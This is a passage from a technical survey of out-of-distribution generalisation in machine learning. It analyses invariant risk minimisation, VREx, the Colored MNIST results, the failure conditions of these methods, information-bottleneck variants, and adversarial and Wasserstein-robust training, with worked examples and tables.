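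At its pooled weight, the colour model is 85% confident, which is too low for one training domain and too high for the other. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ERM has no reason to change the weight. IRMv1 squares them first, and they add up. But the penalty is small next to the difference in risk, and shape wins only when $0.845+0.015\lambda$ exceeds 1.125, which requires $\lambda$ above about 19. (If the colour model can also adjust its weight to reduce the penalty, the threshold rises slightly, to about 19.5.)

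If the network can use both features, ERM gives shape a weight of 1.10 and colour a weight of 1.73, for a summed risk of 0.709. Colour determines the prediction whenever the two disagree, so test accuracy is still 10%. This model's penalty is only 0.0067, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 62 before a model using shape alone has a lower IRMv1 objective. Models that use both features but give colour less weight can have a lower objective than either, so the weight on colour approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it at a finite $\lambda$.

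Kamath and colleagues find the same pattern with squared error. In the test domain, where colour reverses, the ERM predictor has a loss of 0.985, which is worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. The IRM predictor has a loss of 0.375, the same as in training.

Minimising the risk in the worst training domain, instead of the sum of the risks, would not remove the need for the penalty in this example. A colour model with weight 1.39 has a risk of 0.36 in one domain and 0.50 in the other, while shape has 0.56 in both, so colour still has the lower worst-domain risk. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, worst-domain training leads to a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in every mixture of these two domains, so reweighting them cannot reveal that the correlation might reverse.

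### The original Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the two Colored MNIST training domains and tested them on a domain where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. They report means and standard deviations over ten runs. The row for worst-domain training comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020), which repeated the experiment with the same hyperparameters.

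| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| Worst-domain training | 88.9 ± 0.3% | 22.3 ± 4.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM's training accuracy is almost 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy is nearly 50 points higher. IRM still seems to rely on colour a little. Its accuracy falls by about four points between training and testing, while the greyscale network, which ignores colour, scores about the same in both. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the probability of the label against the network's output in each domain. The curves were closer together for IRM than for ERM but separated at extreme outputs, which they attributed to the small number of examples there. ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% means it must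 have memorised some individual labels, since no rule based on digit and colour can exceed 85% on average.

The 66.9% accuracy overstates what a user without test data could expect. Krueger and colleagues mark results in their version of the table as tuned on the test set, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got only about 10% from IRM when they selected models using validation data from the training domains.

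Training is most sensitive to when the penalty starts, and a strong penalty from the beginning ruins it. In the toy example, a model that outputs zero for every input has no penalty, because rescaling zero changes nothing. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, the objective for a shape-only model is 1.39 at weight 0, about 9.3 at weight 0.5 and 1.12 at the correct weight, 1.10. A network whose outputs start near zero would have to pass through these higher values to reach the solution, and gradient descent will not do that.

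The remedy is to train first with essentially no penalty and then raise its weight sharply. According to the notes to an independent reimplementation, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the original code works this way, and training should effectively start as ERM. Krueger and colleagues found that the best time to raise the weight was after about 100 epochs. Raising it much later also fails, because the network begins to memorise its training examples. Once it fits nearly all of them, its losses and their gradients are close to zero in every domain, and so is the penalty. ERM alone eventually reduces the IRMv1 penalty in this way, while the network still relies on colour.

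They suggest raising the penalty when the network starts to overfit, which one can detect from the training domains alone. On Colored MNIST this rule gives a good time to raise it, but they found the rule by looking at Colored MNIST runs and say it needs testing on another task.

Arjovsky and colleagues also ran IRM on linear problems that extend the regression example to ten-dimensional causes and effects, some with hidden common causes and some with the inputs scrambled. They used three training domains and chose $\lambda$ by validation on one of them, so these results don't depend on test data. IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

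### Penalising differences in risk

Variance risk extrapolation (VREx), which Krueger and colleagues introduced, replaces the gradient penalty with the variance of the risks across the $m$ training domains:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big)+\sum_{e=1}^{m}R^e(f).$$

A model that relies on a spurious feature usually does better in domains where the feature is more reliable. In the toy example, the pooled colour model has risks of 0.336 and 0.509. Their variance is 0.0075, exactly half the IRMv1 penalty at that weight, and $\beta$ must exceed about 37 before the shape model has the lower objective. Minimising the variance can make the model worse in its best domain, because it gives up colour, which was most reliable there.

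On Colored MNIST, with the hyperparameters that Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM, VREx reached 68.7 ± 0.9% accuracy in the test domain. IRM reached 66.9 ± 2.5%, so the difference is within the noise, and the same caveat about tuning applies to both results.

The IRM and VREx penalties can favour different rules when some domains are harder than others. In the regression example, the correct rule "predict $X_1$" has a squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so VREx penalises it. The rule "predict $X_2$" has an error of 1 in both, and no other linear rule has equal errors. With a large enough $\beta$, VREx therefore selects the spurious variable. IRM does not penalise "predict $X_1$" because the best coefficient on $X_1$ is 1 in both domains, whatever the noise.

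Krueger and colleagues saw the same weakness in their own experiments. In one linear problem where the noise in the target varied between domains, the squared error in the weights on the non-causal variables was 19.2 ± 3.3 for VREx and 0.10 ± 0.02 for IRM. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes the condition behind VREx as strictly stronger than IRM's, because it requires the whole distribution of the label given the features to stay the same, not only its mean.

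VREx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs also changes between training domains. Krueger and colleagues built three variants of Colored MNIST in which the domains differ in the frequency of the two classes, of particular digits, or of shades of red and green. They tried 340 random hyperparameter settings at each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was strong, IRM never beat chance in the test domain, while VREx did with 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the settings in the three variants. VREx can therefore work where IRM fails, but the settings that work would be hard to find without test data.

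### What IRM assumes about the data

IRM needs domain labels, and the division into domains must be informative. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariant relation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of language inference in which IRM helped little when the domains were genres of text, but helped more when the experimenters built domains that differed in the strength of a known bias.

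The strength of the spurious correlation must vary substantially across the training domains, because the penalty grows with the square of the difference. If the colour rates in the toy example were 0.86 and 0.84, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 460, instead of 19, for the objective to favour shape over colour. With limited data, a difference this small might also be impossible to distinguish from sampling noise.

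IRM is attractive in large part because the training domains need not contain the reversal itself. Two domains where colour matches the label at rates of 0.9 and 0.8 are enough to show that colour is unreliable, and a model that ignores colour is unaffected when the rate drops to 0.1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance carries over from the training domains to all others, but their proof covers only linear models and requires enough sufficiently different domains. The number required grows with the dimension of the data. Two domains were enough on Colored MNIST, which has one spurious feature, but in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more domains than there are spurious dimensions.

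Finally, the invariant feature must predict the label well enough to be useful on its own. Discarding a spurious feature lowers accuracy wherever the correlation persists. Grunenwald and colleagues measured this trade-off on text. They planted shortcuts in three datasets by three different mechanisms, such as inserting a word that matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training domain and 90% in the other. They trained a linear classifier on the features of a fixed language model.

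When the test data reversed the shortcut, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, IRM lost by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Complete reversal is the most favourable test for IRM, so someone who expects the correlation to weaken only slightly might reasonably prefer ERM.

The relation between the invariant feature and the label must also be the same in every training domain. This requirement is stricter in classification than in regression. In regression, extra noise in $Y$ leaves the best coefficient for $X_1$ at 1. In classification, if annotators make more mistakes at one hospital than at another, the probability of a label given the same tissue differs between the hospitals. A model that uses only the tissue is then too confident in one domain or not confident enough in the other, and IRMv1 penalises it just as it penalises a model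 that uses colour.

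## Where invariant risk minimisation fails

IRM improves on ERM only if several conditions hold. The feature values in the test domain must also occur in training, and the training domains must be numerous and varied enough to expose every spurious feature. The IRMv1 penalty must detect violations of the full IRM constraint, and the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk must perform well in the test domain. ERM must also be prone to rely on the spurious feature. Each condition can fail, and the resulting model is then usually no better than ERM's and sometimes worse.

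### Feature values that never occur in training

Take the toy example of shape ($x_1$) and colour ($x_2$), and add an input $u$ that equals 0 throughout training, like a corner pixel that is always black. The model's score is now $s=v_1x_1+v_2x_2+au$. Write $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ for the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the score, and $g_e=\mathbb{E}[\ell'(s,y)\,s]$ for the gradient that IRMv1 squares in domain $e$. The risk and the penalty depend on the new weight $a$ as follows:

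$$\frac{\partial R^e}{\partial a}=\mathbb{E}[\ell'(s,y)\,u]=0,\qquad \frac{\partial g_e^2}{\partial a}=2g_e\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell''(s,y)\,s+\ell'(s,y))\,u\big]=0.$$

Both derivatives are zero because $u$ is always 0 in training, so neither ERM nor IRM changes $a$ from its starting value. Suppose that value is 3, and that $u=1$ for every test image. The shape classifier, with its weight of 1.10, then gives scores of 4.10 and 1.90 instead of 1.10 and −1.10. It assigns every image to the same class, and its accuracy drops from 75% to 50%. The ERM model, which also uses colour, also gets 50%, since even its lowest score is now 0.17. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that pulls weights towards zero, would remove the problem for both methods.

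Real diversity shift is rarely this simple. A sketch uses the same input pixels as a photograph, and training has set the weights on those pixels. The network's response to pencil lines is therefore a by-product of what it learned from other images. Networks trained with IRM and ERM may learn different things from those images, so they can respond differently to a sketch.

For example, if we drop $u$ again and set colour to 3 throughout the test domain, when it was always −1 or +1 in training, the ERM model adds 1.73 × 3 = 5.19 to every score and its accuracy falls to 50%. A model that uses only shape stays at 75%. IRM does better than ERM here only because the link between colour and label varied across the training domains. IRM therefore protects against unseen values of a feature it has already learned to ignore, but not against a drawing style whose effect on the network never showed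 up in training. When people say that IRM fails under diversity shift, they mostly mean that it does no better than ERM.

The invariant features can also take new values at test time, and then any method can fail. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a linear classification problem in which the label depends on which side of a flat boundary the invariant features lie. If the training features are bounded and leave a gap around the boundary, slightly tilted boundaries fit the training data just as well as the true one. A test domain may then contain examples to which these boundaries assign different labels. For any deterministic algorithm, there is some permitted test domain where its error exceeds the minimum.

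This theorem does not apply to linear regression, because enough data on one interval determine the slope of a line everywhere. It rules out a guarantee only for the worst test domain, so a method with a good built-in preference among boundaries may still do well on a particular domain. Because the theorem covers every algorithm, it is no reason to prefer ERM to IRM.

### Too few domains

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied IRM with unlimited data, so that any failure would come from the objective rather than sampling noise. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The invariant features $z_c$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every domain. The $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the domain. The input is a function of $z_c$ and $z_e$ from which one could in principle recover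 both.

If that function is linear, the outcome depends on how the number of training domains, $E$, compares with $d_e$:

- If $E>d_e$, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint and has a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features.
- If $E\le d_e$ and the domain means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint. It has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM prefers it.

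A combination of spurious features can satisfy the constraint even when each feature alone does not. Suppose there are two training domains and two spurious features, grass and blue sky, each with variance 1. In one domain their means given the label $y$ are $(2y,0)$, so only grass predicts the label, and in the other they are $(0,2y)$, so only sky does. Neither feature is stable, but (grass + sky)/√2 has mean $\sqrt2\,y$ and variance 1 in both domains. The best classifier therefore gives this combination the same weight in both, so it satisfies the constraint just as an invariant feature would.

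If we add a truly invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1, it gives 84% accuracy on its own, and 96% in both training domains when used with the combination. In a test domain where the means are $(-2,0)$, the model that uses both is only 28% accurate. A third training domain would show that the combination is not invariant, unless its means lay on the line through the other two. The combination alone is 92% accurate in training, so a predictor with no invariant feature can beat the invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever $E\le d_e$ and the spurious signal is strong enough.

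For images, a requirement of $d_e+1$ domains is far milder than the one in the earlier proof by Arjovsky and colleagues, but it is still hard to meet. PACS provides three training domains at a time, which is enough only if $d_e$ is at most two, and photographs, paintings and cartoons surely differ in more than two ways. The only remedy that follows from the theorem is to collect more domains.

More domains may not be enough when the input is a nonlinear function of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor for this case that looks invariant on the training domains but behaves like ERM elsewhere. The construction relies on the fact that, when $d_e$ is large, nearly all samples from a $d_e$-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance lie about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean.

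1. Draw a ball around each cluster of spurious features in training, with a radius slightly larger than $\sqrt{d_e}$. The balls contain almost all the training data.
2. For an input whose spurious features fall inside a ball, output only the invariant features.
3. For any other input, output all the features, and apply the classifier that ERM would have learned.

With radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ for some $\epsilon>1$, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

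$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

For 100 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=2$, $p_\epsilon$ is about 4 in a million. The IRM penalty is at most proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$, up to a factor that grows much more slowly, so it is practically zero. The predictor also has a slightly lower risk than the invariant one on the few inputs outside the balls, where ERM's classifier does better, so the training objective does not favour the invariant predictor over it.

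If the test domain's mean is far enough from all the training clusters, nearly every test input falls outside the balls and receives the ERM prediction. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, and ERM's classifier predicted reasonably well in every training domain, the error can exceed about 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that neither IRM nor alternatives such as VREx fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting.

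That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem proves only that a bad solution with a nearly optimal objective exists, not that gradient descent finds it. A network would have to learn to ignore the background inside the balls and use it everywhere else, and it is not obvious why training would produce that behaviour. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example relies on domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The test domain also lies where the training density is almost zero, which the estimator of Ye and colleagues would count as diversity shift, whatever happens to the correlations. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to Colored MNIST, where the test images have the same two colours as the training images.

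The number of training domains needed also depends on how the domains vary. Kamath and colleagues consider families of domains controlled by a parameter, with finitely many possible inputs and labels. If every probability is an analytic function of the parameter, meaning that its values on any short interval determine it everywhere, then almost any two training domains are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across the family. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, as their counterexample shows. For the first quarter of the parameter's range, the label disagrees with shape 10% of the time while the reliability of colour varies. After that, the reliability of colour stays fixed and shape becomes steadily less reliable. Even infinitely many training domains from the first quarter would not show this later change.

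### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the outputs would lower the risk, which is weaker than the full constraint. Kamath and colleagues found a case in which this difference makes IRMv1 perform worse than ERM.

They use the two-bit version of Colored MNIST with different rates. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The loss is half the squared error, and the predictor is $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Let $a=0.8$ be the correlation of shape with the label, and let $b$ be the correlation of colour with the label, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in the two training domains. The gradient with respect to the dummy scale factor vanishes when

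$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2ab=w_1a+w_2b.$$

Subtracting the equation for one domain from the equation for the other leaves $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2=0$, which gives the intended predictor $0.8x_1$ (or the useless predictor 0). The other is $w_1=1/(2a)=0.625$, and substituting it back gives

$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}}\approx\pm0.331.$$

The predictor $0.625x_1+0.331x_2$ thus has no penalty in either domain, although it uses colour. (Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper, supplied this derivation.)

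The penalty misses this predictor because its errors on different inputs cancel. When shape and colour agree, the predictor's output is ±0.956, but the expected label is ±0.946 in one domain and ±0.929 in the other, so it is overconfident. When they disagree, its output is ±0.294, but the expected label is ±0.385 and ±0.5 respectively, so it is underconfident. The gradient averages over both groups and is exactly zero in each domain. The predictor would fail the full constraint, which applies to each group separately.

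| Loss | ERM | Full IRM | Zero IRMv1 penalty | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour agrees at 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, colour agrees at 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, colour agrees at 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The third column is the limit of IRMv1 as the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows. Raising $\lambda$ moves the model away from ERM in the wrong direction, increasing the weight on colour from 0.246 to 0.331. Adding training domains does not help if colour agrees with the label more than about 72% of the time in all of them. The loss in the test domain is more than twice that of the intended predictor.

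This example is limited evidence against IRMv1 for two reasons. First, all its predictors except the constant one classify by shape, so they have 90% accuracy in the test domain, and only their confidence suffers. Second, the bad solution exists only if shape agrees with the label more than 85.4% of the time (or more than 92.3% in a similar example with logistic loss). In the original Colored MNIST, that rate is 75%, so this bad solution does not exist.

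Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on real digit images with these rates, using 100 random combinations of hyperparameters and training data. IRMv1 had been clearly better than ERM on the original Colored MNIST, but here the two had about the same test loss. The calculation had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM. This predicted failure was more visible in a network that processed digit and colour separately, especially when the experimenters made colour the invariant feature instead of digit.

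Enforcing the full constraint instead is impossible with finite data, because two samples from the same distribution never have exactly the same correlations, so a strict comparison rejects every useful feature. Kamath and colleagues show this even for the scalar version. They took three domains in which IRM works, with shape agreeing at 0.75 in each, and changed the rates slightly to imitate sampling noise, with those for shape becoming 0.755, 0.745 and 0.749. The only predictor that still met the constraint was the constant 0. IRMv1 behaved almost normally at small $\lambda$ but switched abruptly to this constant as $\lambda$ increased, so a larger penalty does not always approximate the intended solution more closely. They suggest allowing a small violation $\varepsilon$ of the full constraint, but say that implementing this in practice remains an open challenge.

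### Choosing the wrong invariant features

Even with perfect data, several predictors can satisfy IRM's full invariance constraint. IRM picks the one with the lowest training risk, which is not always the safest on unseen domains. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the expected label is $0.3x_1$ given $x_1$ alone and $0.3x_2$ given $x_2$ alone. How the label depends on both features together changes between domains, so an invariant predictor can use either feature but not both.

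The first feature is nonzero two-thirds of the time everywhere. The second is nonzero with probability $\tfrac23-2\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the domain and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. The losses of the two predictors are

$$L(0.3x_1)=0.47,\qquad L(0.3x_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is negative in every training domain, IRM selects the second feature because it is informative more often in those domains. As $\theta$ approaches 1/3 in the test domain, that feature is almost always 0 and the loss rises to 0.50, no better than a constant guess. The gap of 0.03 is small, but the mechanism is plausible in real images, where an animal's markings may have the same meaning in every photograph and still be invisible in a silhouette.

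A model might do better by learning as many invariant features as possible when those features can be used together. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, argue that methods such as IRM discard useful invariant detail along with the spurious features. They call this over-invariance, and define a subset of the invariant features as over-invariant if it predicts the label as well as the full set in training but not in the test domain. Kim and colleagues (CVPR 2025) make a related argument for learning enough invariant features.

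Wang and colleagues looked for over-invariance in synthetic data with eight invariant and eight spurious dimensions. Each invariant dimension has mean $10y$, and the standard deviations are 5, 3, 1 and 0.1, with two dimensions at each level. The spurious features agree with the label 70% of the time in training and 30% in the test domain. After training small networks with IRMv1 and VREx, they set all inputs except one group of dimensions to zero and measured the size of the representation, which they call the group's strength. Strengths differed between groups over ten random seeds, and Wang and colleagues interpret the low ones as neglected invariant features.

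This is weak evidence, because we should expect unequal strengths from a good classifier. The best linear classifier for independent Gaussian features weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, so it would give a dimension with standard deviation 0.1 a weight 2,500 times as large as one with standard deviation 5. The test also compares only IRMv1 and VREx, and without an ERM network we cannot tell whether the invariance penalty caused the differences. Wang and colleagues also have evidence from graph data, where invariant learning methods tended to pick out only part of the subgraph that determines the label, or only one of several such subgraphs.

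Their fix, DivIL, keeps the invariance penalty and adds unsupervised contrastive learning. This trains the network to give two randomly altered copies of the same input similar features, whatever the label, which encourages it to keep details it would not need to predict the label. Some of those details may be spurious, so DivIL also sets part of the contrastive features to zero to make shortcuts harder to learn. Wang and colleagues report improved OOD performance on 12 datasets of images, text and graphs. This improvement does not by itself confirm that over-invariance was the problem, since contrastive learning might also help ERM.

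### When ERM has no reason to use the spurious feature

In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and colour agrees with the labels, including the wrong ones. Colour therefore provides information about the label that the digit does not, and ERM uses it no matter how much training data there is. In most image datasets, the background adds no information about the label once the object is known, because the person labelling a photograph of an animal, for example, looks at the animal.

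Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how much data the two methods need in each situation. They first assumed that the expected label given the whole input is the same in every domain, and that every domain covers the same inputs. With unlimited data, ERM and IRM then learn the same rule, and it is the right one. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

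$$n_{\text{ERM}}=\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta},\qquad n_{\text{IRM}}=\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4|H|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

samples. Here $|H|$ is the number of candidate models, $L$ and $L'$ are bounds on the loss and its gradient, and $\epsilon$ is the violation of the constraint that IRM tolerates. With a million candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and an $\epsilon$ that is not too small, IRM's number is about 4% higher than ERM's. These are upper bounds on the data required, so their similarity does not prove that the methods perform equally well, but it gives no reason to expect an advantage from IRM.

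ERM is biased even with infinite data when a hidden variable affects both the label and a spurious feature, or when the label itself affects that feature. But for linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM's weights come within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the ideal ones, with a number of samples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. (They corrected an error in an earlier proof without changing the main findings.) The guarantee requires a number of domains that grows as $n^p$ for a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ input variables, which is on the order of a thousand for a cubic in ten variables.

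They tested the distinction on variants of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images and ten trials at each size. In one variant, they left the labels correct and created the correlation by selection. They coloured digits at random, then kept mostly images whose colour matched the label for training and mostly images whose colour didn't for the test domain. Colour agreed with the label at the same rates as in the original dataset, 90% and 80% in training and 10% in the test domain, but IRM and ERM performed similarly. IRM did better on the original dataset and on two variants where colour depended at least partly on whether the experimenters had flipped the label. When colour depended only on the flip, IRM had an error of about 45% and ERM about 70%, but guessing gives 50%, so even here IRM's advantage has little practical use.

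IRM gains nothing on the variant of Colored MNIST with correct labels, even though its correlation shift is large by the formula of Ye and colleagues. A network that recognises the digits can reach almost zero loss in every training domain, and the penalty then vanishes, as it does when a network memorises its training examples. The penalty can affect training on standard Colored MNIST because the labels are noisy, so results there may not predict how IRM performs on photographs with reliable labels.

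Both methods do badly on this variant, although in theory they should learn the right rule because every combination of digit and colour occurs in training. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) explain how this happens. They consider an invariant feature $x_1$ that is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, and a spurious feature $x_2$ that equals $x_1$ more than half the time. The rule "predict 1 if $x_1+0.5x_2\ge0.75$" is correct for all four combinations. It makes no errors in any training domain, so it satisfies the IRM constraint if risk is measured as the share of errors, and even infinitely many domains of this kind would not rule it out.

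The reliance on $x_2$ is harmless as long as $x_2$ stays 0 or 1, even if its correlation with the label reverses. But if $x_2$ takes the new value 2, the rule predicts 1 for every example and its accuracy falls to 50%. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in the more general linear problem, ERM and IRM succeed if the test domain contains only combinations of feature values that occur in training. They also prove that both methods fail under diversity shift in which the spurious features can take new values.

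Their repair is an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little information about the input as possible. If $x_2$ equals $x_1$ 90% of the time, the pair carries 1.47 bits of information, while $x_1$ alone carries 1 bit and still predicts the label perfectly. The bottleneck therefore discards $x_2$. Entropy is hard to minimise directly, so they penalise the variance of the model's output, which limits how large the entropy can be:

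$$\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big].$$

IB-ERM uses only the information bottleneck penalty ($\lambda=0$), while IB-IRM also uses the invariance penalty. The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance penalty when labels are noisy, because a spurious feature may be both simpler and more predictive than the invariant ones. In the linear problem with reliable labels, both methods provably succeed when spurious features take new values, provided that the invariant features take only values seen in training and the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise.

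The table gives the methods' classification errors on two synthetic linear problems from an earlier benchmark, one in which the invariant features contain all the information about the label and one in which they do not. A model trained on data without the spurious correlation has an error of 0.00 or 0.01 in every row.

| Problem | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information, 3 domains | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.45 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
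| Full information, 6 domains | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.43 ± 0.11 |
| Partial information, 3 domains | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.48 ± 0.07 |
| Partial information, 6 domains | 0.33 ± 0.18 | 0.26 ± 0.20 | 0.14 ± 0.18 | 0.19 ± 0.19 |

The bottleneck clearly fixes ERM when the invariant features are fully informative. The case for IB-IRM is much weaker. Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows whether the invariant features are fully informative, because it is the only method with a guarantee either way. But with six domains, it fails on the problem that IB-ERM solves, and on the other problem the error bars are too wide to distinguish it from IRM or even ERM. It also did worse than IB-ERM on a dataset built from COCO photographs, which they attribute to how the penalty weights were tuned. Better tuning might help, but it is unclear how a user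 would do it without test data.

The information bottleneck also conflicts with DivIL. The bottleneck discards every detail that the training labels do not require, which is the right choice if the test domain brings new values of a spurious feature. DivIL tries to keep such details, and this is better when the test domain lacks some of the invariant features that were sufficient in training. Both situations are forms of diversity shift, and it may not be possible to tell from the training domains alone which one to expect.

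## Adversarial training on single images

IRM constrains a model only at feature values that occur in the training domains. Sample-wise adversarial training (AT) also constrains it at unseen inputs close to a training image. AT pools the data from all domains, as ERM does, so it needs no domain labels. It gives each image its own worst-case perturbation.

### The objective and how to solve it

AT replaces the average loss with an average of worst cases:

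$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),y).$$

For a deep network, no formula gives the worst $\delta$. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss here despite its name. With $p=\infty$ it repeats the step

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each component, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every pixel's change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, took eight steps per image on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet.

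Each step needs another pass through the network, so AT is slow. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) report in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that their version takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, and that other versions are about as slow. They also prove that finding the true worst case is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, so PGD may miss it.

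If $\varepsilon$ is small, the loss is nearly linear in $\delta$ within the permitted radius. The best perturbation then raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times a norm of the input gradient, and the objective becomes

$$R^{\text{AT}}(f)\approx R(f)+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

With $p=\infty$, the penalty adds up the absolute values of the gradient over all pixels. Xin and colleagues point out that the penalty resembles that of IRMv1. But IRMv1 averages its gradient over a domain before taking the norm, while AT takes the norm of each image's gradient separately, so gradients on different images cannot cancel.

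### Worst cases over nearby distributions

The argument for using AT on new domains treats a domain as a perturbed version of the training data. The Wasserstein distance, a general form of the earth mover's distance, makes this precise. Let $c(z,z_0)$ be the cost of moving an example from $z_0$ to $z$. The distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other:

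$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}[c(Z,Z')],$$

where $M$ ranges over all ways of pairing examples from $P$ with examples from $Q$. To keep labels fixed, one sets the cost of changing a label to infinity.

AT is already a worst case of this kind. Consider every distribution that one can reach by moving each training input at most $\varepsilon$. The worst of them simply moves each input to its own worst point, so its average loss is the AT objective. Sinha and colleagues limit the average cost instead, so an adversary can move some images far and leave others alone. Their method, known as WRM, rests on a duality result:

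$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_{z}\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,Z)\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The left side is a search over distributions, which is intractable to do directly. The right side perturbs one example at a time and penalises the size of each perturbation with weight $\gamma$. WRM fixes $\gamma$ and trains on the perturbed examples. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the inner problem has a single maximum, which gradient steps find quickly. A large $\gamma$ keeps the perturbations small, so the guarantees cover only what Sinha and colleagues call small to moderate robustness.

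A Wasserstein ball (all the distributions within a given distance) contains distributions with feature values that never occur in training. Reweighting the training data cannot produce those, which makes the approach look suited to diversity shift. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, built a method, ADA, for exactly this purpose. Two images of the same object can differ in almost every pixel, so ADA measures the cost of a change in the network's last hidden layer. It works in rounds:

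1. Train the network for a while on the current dataset.
2. Alter copies of the images by gradient steps that raise the loss minus $\gamma$ times the squared change in the hidden features.
3. Add the altered copies to the dataset with their original labels.

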